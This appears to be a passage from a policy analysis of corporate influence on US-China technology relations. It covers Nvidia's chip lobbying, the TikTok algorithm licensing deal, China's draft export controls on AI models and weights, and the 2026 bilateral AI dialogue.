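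The clearest sign of Nvidia's influence is Trump's remark about the 20 per cent, which shows that Huang changed a term of the deal. The larger decision to sell probably had other causes. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* treats the easing of controls as an implicit admission that Chinese pressure had worked, including pressure through licences for critical raw materials. According to the paper, the Biden administration wanted to keep China as far behind as possible, whereas Trump's officials thought that strict controls would give the market to Huawei. Huang was making the same argument, but officials could have reached it without him. Nvidia also could not prevent the ban of April 2025, which suggests that it did not control the policy.

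The companies also disagreed with each other. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the testing order that Musk and Zuckerberg helped to delay. During the week of the Beijing summit, Anthropic called for stricter export controls, while OpenAI's Chris Lehane proposed a global system of AI governance that China might join, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia fought it, and Congress left it out of the December 2025 defence bill. A president could therefore have found some industry support for either policy.

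### What the companies spent

American law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. Their reports show rapid growth among the AI companies, from a low base:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $24.4 million | $26.3 million |
| Nvidia | $0.6 million | about $4.9 million |
| Anthropic | $0.7 million | about $3.1 million |
| OpenAI | $1.8 million | about $3 million |

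Nvidia's lobbying spending rose more than sevenfold in the year of its chip campaign, which is consistent with an intense effort. The reports list the subjects of lobbying but do not break down spending by subject, so it is unclear how much went to lobbying over chip sales to China. Meta's total also covers subjects such as privacy and child safety.

Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light regulation, reported raising about $50 million in 2025, mostly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that wants stronger safeguards. A third group, which Sacks backs, said it planned to spend $100 million against AI regulation, according to The Daily Signal.

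These sums are poor measures of influence over foreign access. Donors to the election groups are mostly fighting over domestic rules, and two of them have opposing aims. The calls that preceded the cancelled signing in May would have added almost nothing to a company's reported spending, however much they affected the order.

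## TikTok's algorithm and China's export licence

ByteDance, the Beijing company behind the video app TikTok, had to satisfy two governments, while the American technology companies that lobbied over model testing and chip sales dealt with one. From 2020 the United States tried to end Chinese control of TikTok's American business and of the algorithm that chooses which videos people see. China responded by giving itself the power to block the algorithm's export. The dispute ended in January 2026 with a licensed copy of the algorithm on American servers. It is the clearest case so far of a foreign government seeking to control and inspect an AI system that belongs to a private Chinese company.

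### What the algorithm does

TikTok's algorithm is a recommendation system made up of several programs that work in sequence. In a letter, the American senator Edward Markey asked about the usual parts, which pick out candidate videos, remove ineligible ones, classify the content, rank what remains and assemble the feed (Markey, 2026). The ranking depends on predictions of what each person will watch, which the system learns to make from past viewing.

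Anyone who copies the weights of a general-purpose model such as Claude has a working product that can take on almost any request. A recommendation system needs a constant supply of new videos and viewing records, so a copy of TikTok's algorithm would be worth much less without TikTok's users. That probably made ByteDance more willing to license a copy of its algorithm than Anthropic or OpenAI would be to license a copy of their model weights.

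Examiners also look for different things in general-purpose models and recommendation algorithms. They test a general-purpose model mainly to find out what it can do, such as whether it can break into a network, and they can learn a good deal by setting it tasks. With TikTok's algorithm, American officials feared that China would quietly adjust what 170 million users saw. An examiner could easily miss such an adjustment if nobody was making one at the time of the test.

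### Beijing changes the list

In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Gulf News reported that Microsoft and Oracle were among the bidders for a package that also included Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 28 August, during the bidding, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) made its first revision in 12 years to its list of technologies that companies may not export freely. It added 23 items, two of which appeared to cover ByteDance's algorithms, according to Caixin Global (2020). One was "personalized information push service technology based on data analysis", which describes TikTok's feed fairly well.

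The ministry put these items in the restricted category, so a company could still export them with official permission. Deloitte (2020) explained that Chinese rules treat licensing a technology to a foreigner as an export, just like selling it. ByteDance would therefore have needed the ministry's permission even if it had kept ownership of the algorithm and only licensed it to a foreign company.

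The ministry denied that it was targeting any firm, according to Global Times' *China's tech export catalogue revision doesn't target any firms* (2020). The list was old enough to need revising, but the denial is hard to believe because the day after the change, the state news agency Xinhua published an interview in which a trade professor, Cui Fan, advised ByteDance to apply for a licence before exporting such technology.

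No sale followed. American courts blocked a separate order restricting the app, and President Biden replaced it in 2021. The Chinese rule stayed in force, and from then on a buyer needed Beijing's consent as well as ByteDance's to get the algorithm. (In 2026 the ministry proposed limits on foreign access to AI models too.)

### Project Texas

ByteDance then tried to keep TikTok by offering inspection in negotiations with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign ownership of American businesses. TikTok called the plan Project Texas. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from TikTok, whose senior officials briefed academics and think tank researchers, as Lawfare reported.

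In July 2022 TikTok set up an American subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, to handle the parts of the business that worried officials most, such as access to Americans' data and content removal. According to Lawfare, TikTok would nominate the subsidiary's directors and CFIUS would review them, but the board would report to CFIUS rather than ByteDance. Oracle would monitor the data entering and leaving the subsidiary and review the source code. The recommendation system would run inside the United States.

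The plan was close to level 4 on the ladder of access to AI models, which is supervised study of the working system. It went further than Microsoft's review rooms for Windows, because the inspectors would have stayed permanently and an American agency would have overseen the people running the system. ByteDance began carrying out parts of the plan before the US government accepted it, and TikTok and Oracle spent billions of dollars on the work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Oracle's Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025).

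### Why Washington wanted more than inspection

The government rejected the plan after more than two years of talks. Its most concrete objection was the size of the code. David Newman, a Justice Department official, told a court in July 2024 that TikTok's algorithms contained an estimated two billion lines, and that Oracle estimated a review would take three years. Reviewers would have had to check about 1.8 million lines a day while ByteDance's engineers kept changing the code.

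Reviewers could shorten the job by starting with the programs that rank videos. That would not answer Newman's second objection, that reviewing the code could not show what ByteDance would use it for. The same instruction can promote cooking videos for commercial reasons or bury videos about Xinjiang for political ones. Markey raises another problem with the later settlement, which applies equally to Project Texas. ByteDance could include a harmful change in an urgent security fix, forcing reviewers to choose between checking the fix properly and protecting users quickly.

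Officials also doubted that an American subsidiary could be independent while ByteDance owned it. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so ByteDance could not promise to disobey Beijing, whatever it promised Washington about inspection. A firm backed by China's internet regulator also holds a 1 per cent stake and a board seat in the ByteDance company that owns TikTok's core technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China's Digital Platforms* (2026).

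Nobody has shown that Project Texas would have failed in practice. TikTok argued in court that the plan was a milder alternative to a forced sale, but the D.C. Circuit did not test the technical claims itself. The Yale Journal on Regulation reports that Judge Douglas Ginsburg cited the dozens of meetings and scores of drafts officials had gone through, and wrote that the court should respect their conclusion. The court considered the government entitled to decide how much risk to accept.

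### The law of 2024

In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring American app stores and hosting companies to drop TikTok unless ByteDance divested it by 19 January 2025. Inspection alone would not satisfy the law. A sale would count only if the president determined that it met two conditions. First, no foreign adversary could still control the app, which meant, among other things, that ByteDance's stake had to be below 20 per cent. Second, the American business could have no operational relationship with ByteDance, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm".

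TikTok and ByteDance sued, arguing that a sale was not possible "commercially", "technologically" or "legally". According to CBS News, Beijing had vowed to block any sale of the algorithm, which made the legal claim more believable. Putnam argued that tight constraints at home can strengthen a negotiator's position abroad, and here a company used its own government's refusal in the same way.

The argument did not persuade the judges. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law on 6 December 2024. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously on 17 January 2025 that the law did not violate the companies' right to free speech, according to SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*. The ruling confirmed that the US government could close the American market to TikTok, but bringing the algorithm to the United States still required an export licence that no American court could order MOFCOM to issue.

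Three days later Trump returned to office and put off enforcing the law. It penalised companies that carried the app, so he also needed their cooperation. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, describes letters from the attorney general, Pam Bondi, to Apple, Google, Oracle and others, setting out the administration's legal case for not enforcing the law. Rozenshtein considers that case an attack on Congress's powers. The delay gave the two governments time to negotiate.

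### A copy under licence

American and Chinese officials met in Madrid on 14 and 15 September 2025 for trade talks that included TikTok. Wang Jingtao, deputy head of China's internet regulator, said afterwards that the two sides had reached a basic consensus on licensing the algorithm. According to CGTN (2025), he added that his government would examine and approve the export of technology. Ten days later Trump declared that the planned deal complied with the 2024 law. ByteDance signed a binding agreement with investors in December, but TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, told staff that regulators had not yet indicated their approval. Both governments approved the deal in January 2026, according to Semafor's *China, US sign off on TikTok US spinoff* (2026), and the new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, began work on 23 January.

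Its ownership is as follows:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX | 15 per cent each |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1 per cent |
| ByteDance | 19.9 per cent |
| Others | 5 per cent |

ByteDance is the largest single shareholder, with a stake just under the legal limit. Chew sits on the seven-member, majority-American board. The venture controls Americans' data and decides what content to remove. TikTok's global business still runs advertising, marketing and online shopping in the United States, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*.

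The Congressional Research Service reports that ByteDance still owns the algorithm's intellectual property and that the venture is to license a copy. The venture then retrains this copy on American users' data and keeps it in Oracle's cloud. In September 2025, MLex's *TikTok's licensing plan shows app's role as bargaining chip* reported that the licence might last ten years.

Whether that counts as the cooperation Congress banned depends on terms nobody has published. The administration could call it a transfer if ByteDance handed over one copy and gave the venture no further help, but if ByteDance keeps supplying updates, the two companies are cooperating in any ordinary sense. In May 2026, Markey, who had opposed the 2024 law, asked the venture which arrangement it had and whether it would retrain the whole system or only parts of it.

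The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, took a more generous view when deciding whether officials could use TikTok on government phones. Its *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) argues that ByteDance had not developed the current version because the venture was revising the most important part of the software. But retraining changes what a system has learned and may leave its code and design unchanged. The office also took its facts from a letter by the venture's own lawyer. On 10 August the White House lifted the ban on TikTok on government phones.

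Oracle and the venture can inspect the source code continuously, and outside experts audit the security programme. The founding announcement does not mention any right for government officials to inspect the system. Under Project Texas, the subsidiary's board would have answered to CFIUS, so the US government may have lost some direct oversight in the move to American ownership, unless unpublished terms preserve that oversight.

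Less is known about what Beijing approved. Fox Business' *US, China agree to spin off TikTok's US operation* reports that a White House official confirmed China's consent, but no Chinese export licence appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the licence covers later updates or whether Beijing could withdraw it.

### What each side would accept

The parties' conduct suggests which outcomes each would have accepted, though some entries in this table are guesses:

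| Outcome | 2024 law | Trump in 2025 | Beijing | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance keeps TikTok and admits inspectors | No | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
| ByteDance sells TikTok with the algorithm | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ByteDance sells most of TikTok and licenses the algorithm | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TikTok closes in the United States | Yes | No | Rather than sell the algorithm | As a last resort |

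Read strictly, the law allowed only a full sale, which Beijing would have blocked, or closure. But it let the president judge whether a sale qualified, and he made a deal possible by accepting a licence for the algorithm. Washington made most of the concessions. Beijing let a copy go abroad, but a Chinese company still owns the algorithm.

### Did ByteDance get the deal it wanted?

The settlement favoured ByteDance enough to suggest that the company shaped its terms. Fortune (2026) noted that it closely resembles the plan ByteDance proposed years earlier, with Oracle again holding the data and checking the code. ByteDance also still earns substantial revenue from the American business. Its investors did well too. One, Susquehanna, holds a stake in the venture through an affiliate and has an executive on the board.

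The deal only partly resembles Project Texas, which would have left ByteDance owning the whole business. Benefiting from the deal is also weak evidence of having influenced it. Investors who already knew TikTok were natural buyers, so their 30.1 per cent stake does not show that they wrote any of the terms.

This reading also holds that Beijing cared less about the algorithm than about what it could get for releasing it. In support, officials settled the framework in trade talks, and China's commerce ministry linked it to lower barriers to investment. According to Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026), the January structure also looked largely unchanged from what negotiators had reportedly agreed in September. If Beijing had spent those four months worrying about the technology, the terms would probably have changed somewhat. But ByteDance needed part of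 that time to reach agreement with its investors, and Beijing could have settled its technical concerns before the Madrid talks.

Beijing would still hold a veto if it used the export licence to bargain. It could ask for something in return only because the algorithm could not leave China without its permission. ByteDance signed the deal in December, but its signature did not complete it.

It is harder to say whether ByteDance had a veto of its own. By 2025 the company and the Chinese government both preferred a licence to a sale. Under Tsebelis's absorption rule, a veto player that shares another's preferences adds no further constraint, so the outcome doesn't show whether ByteDance could have blocked a deal by itself. The best evidence that their preferences differed comes from 2020, when Beijing changed its export rules while ByteDance was in talks with buyers. Even then, ByteDance may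 have welcomed the obstacle because it faced a forced sale.

Europe may provide a better test of whether ByteDance or Beijing sets the limit on foreign access to TikTok's algorithm. *Germany, Austria want TikTok under EU ownership* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the two countries called for TikTok's EU business to pass to European owners, citing the Chinese state's access to data. TikTok replied that the plan had no merit. European owners who wanted to keep the algorithm would need ByteDance's agreement and a Chinese export licence. If either ByteDance or Beijing accepted terms like the American ones and the other refused them, it would become much clearer which of the two sets the limit.

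## Chinese model developers under state direction

ByteDance and Beijing wanted roughly the same terms for TikTok's algorithm, so that settlement does not show what a Chinese company can do when its government disagrees. A dispute that began in June 2026 is a better test. The commerce ministry, MOFCOM, has been considering how much to restrict foreign use of China's most advanced AI models, and companies have warned it against restricting use too much. Its published proposal is fairly close to what they asked for, but much of the Chinese state wanted the same thing.

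### What officials discussed in June and July

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) led a series of meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai (also called Zhipu). The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters report, based on three unnamed sources, that the talks covered foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Any limits might apply only to future models. Only one source reported the harsher ideas of making it an offence under the national security law to leak or steal a company's AI technology, and of restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups.

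Later in July, the Financial Times reported that officials had discussed limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights while still letting them use the models online, according to OODA Loop's summary, *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. That would have ended the open-weight policy for the best models but let the companies keep their foreign customers.

Some descriptions of the plan mention tiers of control, but the tiers came from legal scholars and not from the ministry. In May, a court within the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe the scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed there:

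- Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source technology.
- Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed.

By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining similar ideas to the public, which suggests official interest but is far from a decision.

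Little is public about how the companies replied. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), industry participants warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder to compete abroad. ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed, so a ban on foreign downloads would have hurt it less than Z.ai, which built its reputation abroad on open weights.

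### The October draft

On 16 October MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the export control list that already covered TikTok's algorithm. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that the list has a restricted category and a prohibited one, for technologies that companies may not export at all. To export unlisted technologies, companies only need to register the contract.

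The prohibited AI items include software that generates and mutates malicious code. They also include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, the ability that made Mythos famous, is restricted rather than prohibited. The list also covers model weights (Stan, *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs*, 2026).

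The exemptions matter more to most developers. Ifeng's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue* (2026) reproduces the ministry's explanation, which turns on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Applied to the ladder of access, the draft would work roughly like this:

| What a foreigner receives | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
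| Answers through an online service (level 2) | No control |
| Supervised study of restricted weights inside China (level 4) | Unclear, because no file leaves the country |
| A private copy of restricted weights (level 5) | Licence needed |
| Restricted weights that the developer publishes for everyone | Automatic licence, issued more or less on filing |
| Weights that are already public | No control |
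| Prohibited technology | No export |

An automatic licence is a weak restriction, but the developer still has to file before it publishes. Officials would then know about a release in time to call the company and ask it to wait.

Only the plan's registration requirement took effect immediately. Under the Ministry of Commerce's Announcement No. 48 (2026), companies must register before they sell a listed technology to a foreigner, license it for use abroad or pass into foreign control. They must state the recipient, country, intended use and expected price. The requirement covers transfers already under way, and companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The licensing rules will not apply until the ministries publish a final list. The public comment period closed on 15 November.

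The announcement left out the harsher ideas from the summer. It creates no new offence for leaks and no general limit on who may fund a start-up, and it offers developers an automatic licence instead of stopping foreign downloads. The ministry said it had listened to the main companies beforehand, and their lobbying may have softened the policy. However, the July reports described options under discussion, and officials often float tough options they do not expect to adopt. Without an earlier draft, outsiders cannot tell how much the companies changed.

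### Control over models and companies

Beijing can direct developers in several ways, including export licensing and registration. Rules in force since August 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that the internet regulator was testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others with large numbers of questions, many of them politically sensitive.

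The same rules require companies to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors, who must keep business secrets confidential. The rules do not apply to models that a company has not offered to the public. Beijing therefore has long experience of querying Chinese models but may have no copy of the weights of unreleased ones.

State shareholdings give officials board seats at some companies. In 2023, a fund backed by the internet regulator took 1 per cent of an Alibaba media subsidiary, and another state-backed firm had already taken a similar stake at ByteDance. The legal basis is narrow, since the rules from 2017 provide for "special management shares" in online news services, and a shareholder's further rights depend on the company's articles of association. A director at a media subsidiary would hear about content policy but might not hear about a model being trained elsewhere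 in the group.

Chinese company law also requires firms to accommodate Communist Party organisations, which the party's constitution calls for wherever three or more members work. In state-owned companies the party organisation takes part in major decisions, while in private ones its formal role is to guide and supervise. When regulators shut down one of ByteDance's apps in 2018, the company's founder publicly apologised and promised to strengthen party work there. The promise followed a regulator's order, so it is poor evidence that the party organisation could have imposed anything by itself.

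Computing power may give officials more leverage than either. Wu and Olcott (2025), in *China tells Alibaba, ByteDance to justify purchases of Nvidia AI chips*, report that regulators asked the two companies why they needed American chips when Chinese ones existed. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese start-ups in particular are short of both chips and capital. A company short of both has good reason to stay on good terms with officials, who can punish it by responding slowly to its requests.

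### Control over people and money

China's exit and entry law lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving if their departure might harm national security. In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. The legal basis for holding passports is less clear, because Chinese law forbids anyone to seize a passport unlawfully. In 2026 The Straits Times reported that China had extended travel curbs to leading AI researchers at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek.

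Under travel limits, the engineers who understand a model would need the state's permission to meet foreign inspectors abroad. The limits also make it harder for an engineer who objects to an order to take a job in another country, which a discontented researcher in California is free to do.

Beijing showed its control over foreign capital in April 2026, when the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus. The start-up makes an AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks. Its Chinese team launched the product in March 2025 and then moved its headquarters to Singapore, but the company kept two affiliates in Beijing. According to Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026), an online digest and not an official record, the agency reasoned that the core technology came from China and that the company had not fully separated from its Beijing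 affiliates. The digest lists three legal grounds: the rules on security review of foreign investment, the technology export list, and the rules on sending data abroad.

A developer that moved its headquarters out of China could still face Chinese control when it sold or shared its technology. Beijing claimed authority over the sale of Manus even though the company had already moved. Officials were also investigating whether other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export law. In early June the government issued further rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data.

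These controls mostly stop things from leaving China. A travel ban keeps a researcher in the country, and the Manus order kept a company out of American ownership. Beijing would need a different kind of order to make a developer show its model to the United States, and it has never publicly given one.

### What the companies have to bargain with

The companies' best asset is that the state cannot easily replace them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power, which put it about two years behind. Because China is so short of chips, it depends on the few teams that can get strong results from weak hardware. The travel curbs suggest that Beijing values these teams' researchers highly, but they also reduce the researchers' freedom to bargain.

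Beijing benefits from open weights in particular. Cheung and Wang explain that Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware directly to a published model. Government and military users can also run the model on their own machines, so no supplier can cut them off. If officials made publishing difficult, they would damage their own chip policy as well as the developers.

Local governments also compete for successful developers. In March 2025, investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu together put about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) into Zhipu. A city that has invested in a developer has an interest in its growth, and has better access to ministries in Beijing than a start-up does. But the investment also makes the city a shareholder, and local officials hoping for promotion would be unlikely to defend a company against a clear order from the central government.

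Foreign sales give the companies another argument for openness. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, told an interviewer that a Chinese developer has to be open to enter the American market, because customers there do not accept its online service. If he is right, the compromise reported in July, which would have blocked downloads but kept online access, would have hurt Zhipu more than it appeared to. But Chinese media described a dispute at Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish weights in full and managers who wanted revenue from online access.

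Listings outside the mainland give Chinese developers limited leverage over the state. Z.ai has traded in Hong Kong since January 2026, and Alibaba trades there and in New York. A harsh order would hurt foreign shareholders and make the next Chinese offering harder to sell, which officials presumably want to avoid. But a Chinese company must file with the securities regulator before it lists outside the mainland, and officials can still punish it afterward. The ride-hailing firm Didi went public in New York in 2021 despite regulators' worries about its data. Within days they removed its app from Chinese app stores, and Didi later left the exchange and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion.

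The companies can also expect some protection in return for obedience. When American developers accused Chinese companies of distillation, MOFCOM publicly defended the companies in a statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

### Moonshot publishes Kimi K3

A developer can publish a model's weights before anyone forbids it, and no regulator can undo the release. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released its Kimi K3 model while China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) was still consulting.

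| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Legal scholars propose tiers of control |
| June | MOFCOM begins its meetings with developers |
| 7 July | Reuters reports the meetings |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases K3 as a service, with the weights to follow |
| 17 July | Beijing publishes plans to share AI with developing countries |
| 27 July | Moonshot uploads the full weights, a day ahead of schedule |
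| 16 October | MOFCOM publishes its draft |

K3 was a strong model that beat every rival in blind tests of one kind of programming. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed such a release. Moonshot may have rushed to get ahead of the ministry.

Moonshot certainly had an incentive to publish K3 before a possible ban. Suppose that publishing at once was worth $100 million to the company, that three more months of work would have raised this to $110 million, and that the company saw a 20 per cent chance of a ban during those months. Waiting would then have been worth 80 per cent of $110 million, or $88 million, which is less than the value of publishing at once. A government that discusses a ban for months before acting gives every developer the same reason to hurry. K3 seems to have benefited Moonshot greatly, since TechRepublic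 reports that demand for it helped raise the company's annual recurring revenue to $300 million and that the company was reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong.

The dates do not fit well with the idea that Moonshot rushed to release the model before regulators could stop it. Moonshot announced the model 11 days before it published the weights, which gave officials ample time to intervene. A company trying to avoid intervention would have published the weights first. Uploading them a day early looks more like ordinary scheduling. Reuters did not name Moonshot among the companies at the meetings, though Moonshot almost certainly saw the news reports.

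It seems more likely that Beijing was content to allow K3's release. On 17 July the government was promising AI to developing countries at a conference in Shanghai, where 29 countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization. Blocking the most talked-about Chinese model that week would have been embarrassing. A senior engineer at Zhipu also told Cheung and Wang that publishing today's largest models changes little for national security. Few people have the computers to run them at scale, and the United States, which has those computers, already has stronger models.

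Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* advised readers in the summer to watch how the big laboratories released their next models, because a policy change would probably appear there first. Those releases showed little change in policy by October. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download within a week of the draft export controls, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

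### State strategy or bargaining

Scholars disagree about this relationship, and some see the companies as carrying out a national plan. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), written for a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that China has committed itself fully to open-source AI. Wide use abroad leads to improvements, which attract more users. Cheung and Wang also call Beijing's support for open weights a calculated strategy, and quote a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too. More broadly, Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai argued in *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (2022) that the party now puts political control ahead of growth, and that its influence over private firms blurs the line between them and the state.

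The other view goes back to Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's *Policy Making in China* (1988). They studied energy projects and found authority so divided among ministries and provinces that little could happen until the officials involved had bargained and agreed. A company can exploit such divisions by finding an ally in one part of the government against another. Possible allies include Zhipu's city shareholders and the officials who want open models to support Chinese chips.

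The AI case only partly fits the picture of a divided state. The planning agency attended MOFCOM's meetings on restricting models, and in July it published the action plan for sharing AI with developing countries. Both aims therefore exist within one agency, which suggests a government weighing a trade-off more than a feud between ministries. Cheung and Wang write that the developers also have commercial reasons for publishing weights. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed course after seeing the attention DeepSeek's open R1 model attracted. Companies need little pressure to follow a plan they find profitable, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they are obeying the state.

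Both accounts can be true at different times. Before the leadership has decided, companies can lobby, recruit allies and publish weights that cannot be recalled. After it has decided, they appear to comply, as Didi did. There is no public case of a developer publishing weights that Beijing had clearly told it to withhold, or refusing a foreign inspection that Beijing had clearly ordered. Such a case would distinguish the two accounts.

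### How quickly Beijing could open an unreleased model

If China's leadership agreed to let American examiners study the weights of an unreleased Alibaba model, the export rules would be a small obstacle, because the same government grants the licences. The regulations give MOFCOM 30 working days to decide whether a company may negotiate a transfer of restricted technology, and another 15 to issue the licence after the contract is signed. Those periods total nine weeks, but officials could act much faster. If the technology were on the prohibited list, they would first have to change the list or make an exception.

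The D.C. Circuit took 200 days over Anthropic's first petition alone, and compulsory foreign access would probably also need a new law. Alibaba could in theory go to court too, but a Chinese judge would be very unlikely to suspend a national security decision by the party leadership, so the company would probably not try. Beijing could therefore deliver some kind of access within weeks. Washington could be just as quick with a willing developer, but an American president facing an unwilling one might need a year or more.

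It is less certain that Beijing could deliver the right model. Its officials would depend on Alibaba's engineers, who could pass off an older or weakened version as the best one without the officials noticing. Officials can threaten far worse than a lost contract if a company deceives them, which must deter most such attempts, but these threats don't give them the skill to detect deception.

Beijing also has less reason to make the offer for the models it would have to guard most closely. The draft would prohibit exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, and the United States might want to examine just such a model.

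### Whether the Americans would believe it

The control that lets Beijing act quickly also makes its demonstrations harder to trust. If the state can order a company to open a model, it can also order the company to present a weaker one and keep the substitution secret. To do the same, an American administration would need the cooperation of a private developer's managers and many of its staff, any of whom might resign or talk to a journalist. This gives a Chinese examiner some protection, though far from a guarantee, since a small American team with security clearances could probably keep a secret too. In China, travel curbs already make it harder for an insider to leave and speak freely, and the proposed national security offence for leaks would make speaking at all riskier.

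Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, which partly makes up for this. American researchers can download the models, measure them and estimate how fast each developer is improving. Suppose an American analyst puts the chance that China is hiding a stronger model at 30 per cent. A demonstration of a weaker model would not change that estimate, because it would look the same whether or not a stronger one existed. But suppose a hidden model would have a two in three chance of becoming public within six months, because its developer would publish it or sell access to it. If none appeared in that time, the analyst could lower the estimate to 12.5 per cent.

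This check is slow and imperfect. A developer caught with a better model could say it trained the model after the inspection, and the examiners would struggle to prove otherwise. The check also works only for companies that want customers, and would not reveal a model built for the military.

How much American examiners would have to rely on the demonstration also depends on what MOFCOM finally decides. Under the October draft, most developers could keep publishing their models, and outsiders could compare those with whatever Beijing chose to show. If the government instead adopted the scholars' strictest tier and kept China's most capable models closed, the examiners would have to rely much more heavily on the demonstration.

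## The US-China talks of 2026 and the companies' part in them

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and their governments discussed AI each time. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but no published outcome lets either side examine the other's models. The governments' own secrecy and the early stage of the talks explain this better than possible resistance from developers, since there is little public sign that anyone asked developers to allow such access.

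### Beijing in May

The White House's summary of the Beijing summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and two new boards for trade and investment, but not AI. Most of what is known about the AI talks comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 14 May he said that the delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" away from the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). Each government can pursue that aim by guarding its own country's models, without seeing the other's.

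The two sides did not formalise the dialogue in May. They had reason to be careful, because an earlier attempt in Geneva in 2024 had achieved little. Singer (2026) recalls in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

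### New York and Washington in September

The first official session took place on 20 September at JPMorgan's New York headquarters. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's state news agency listed AI among the subjects of the talks but did not mention the proposal.

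Four days later, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump seemed to rule out any agreement. He posted that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Yet both governments then announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. China's version, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026, item 7), provides for an exchange of views on "risks and benefits related to AI" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

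The American wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical, except that it uses the Trump administration's preferred term, "super intelligence". The close match is good evidence that the two sides had agreed on a text. But the text has little substance. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Neither version mentions testing or access to models.

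### Bessent's agenda and the Shenzhen summit

Testing first appeared on the published agenda on 10 November, when Bessent spoke in New York before leaving for Shenzhen. He said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. He also repeated the plan for a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was an American official's forecast, and China's September list contains no such commitment on testing.

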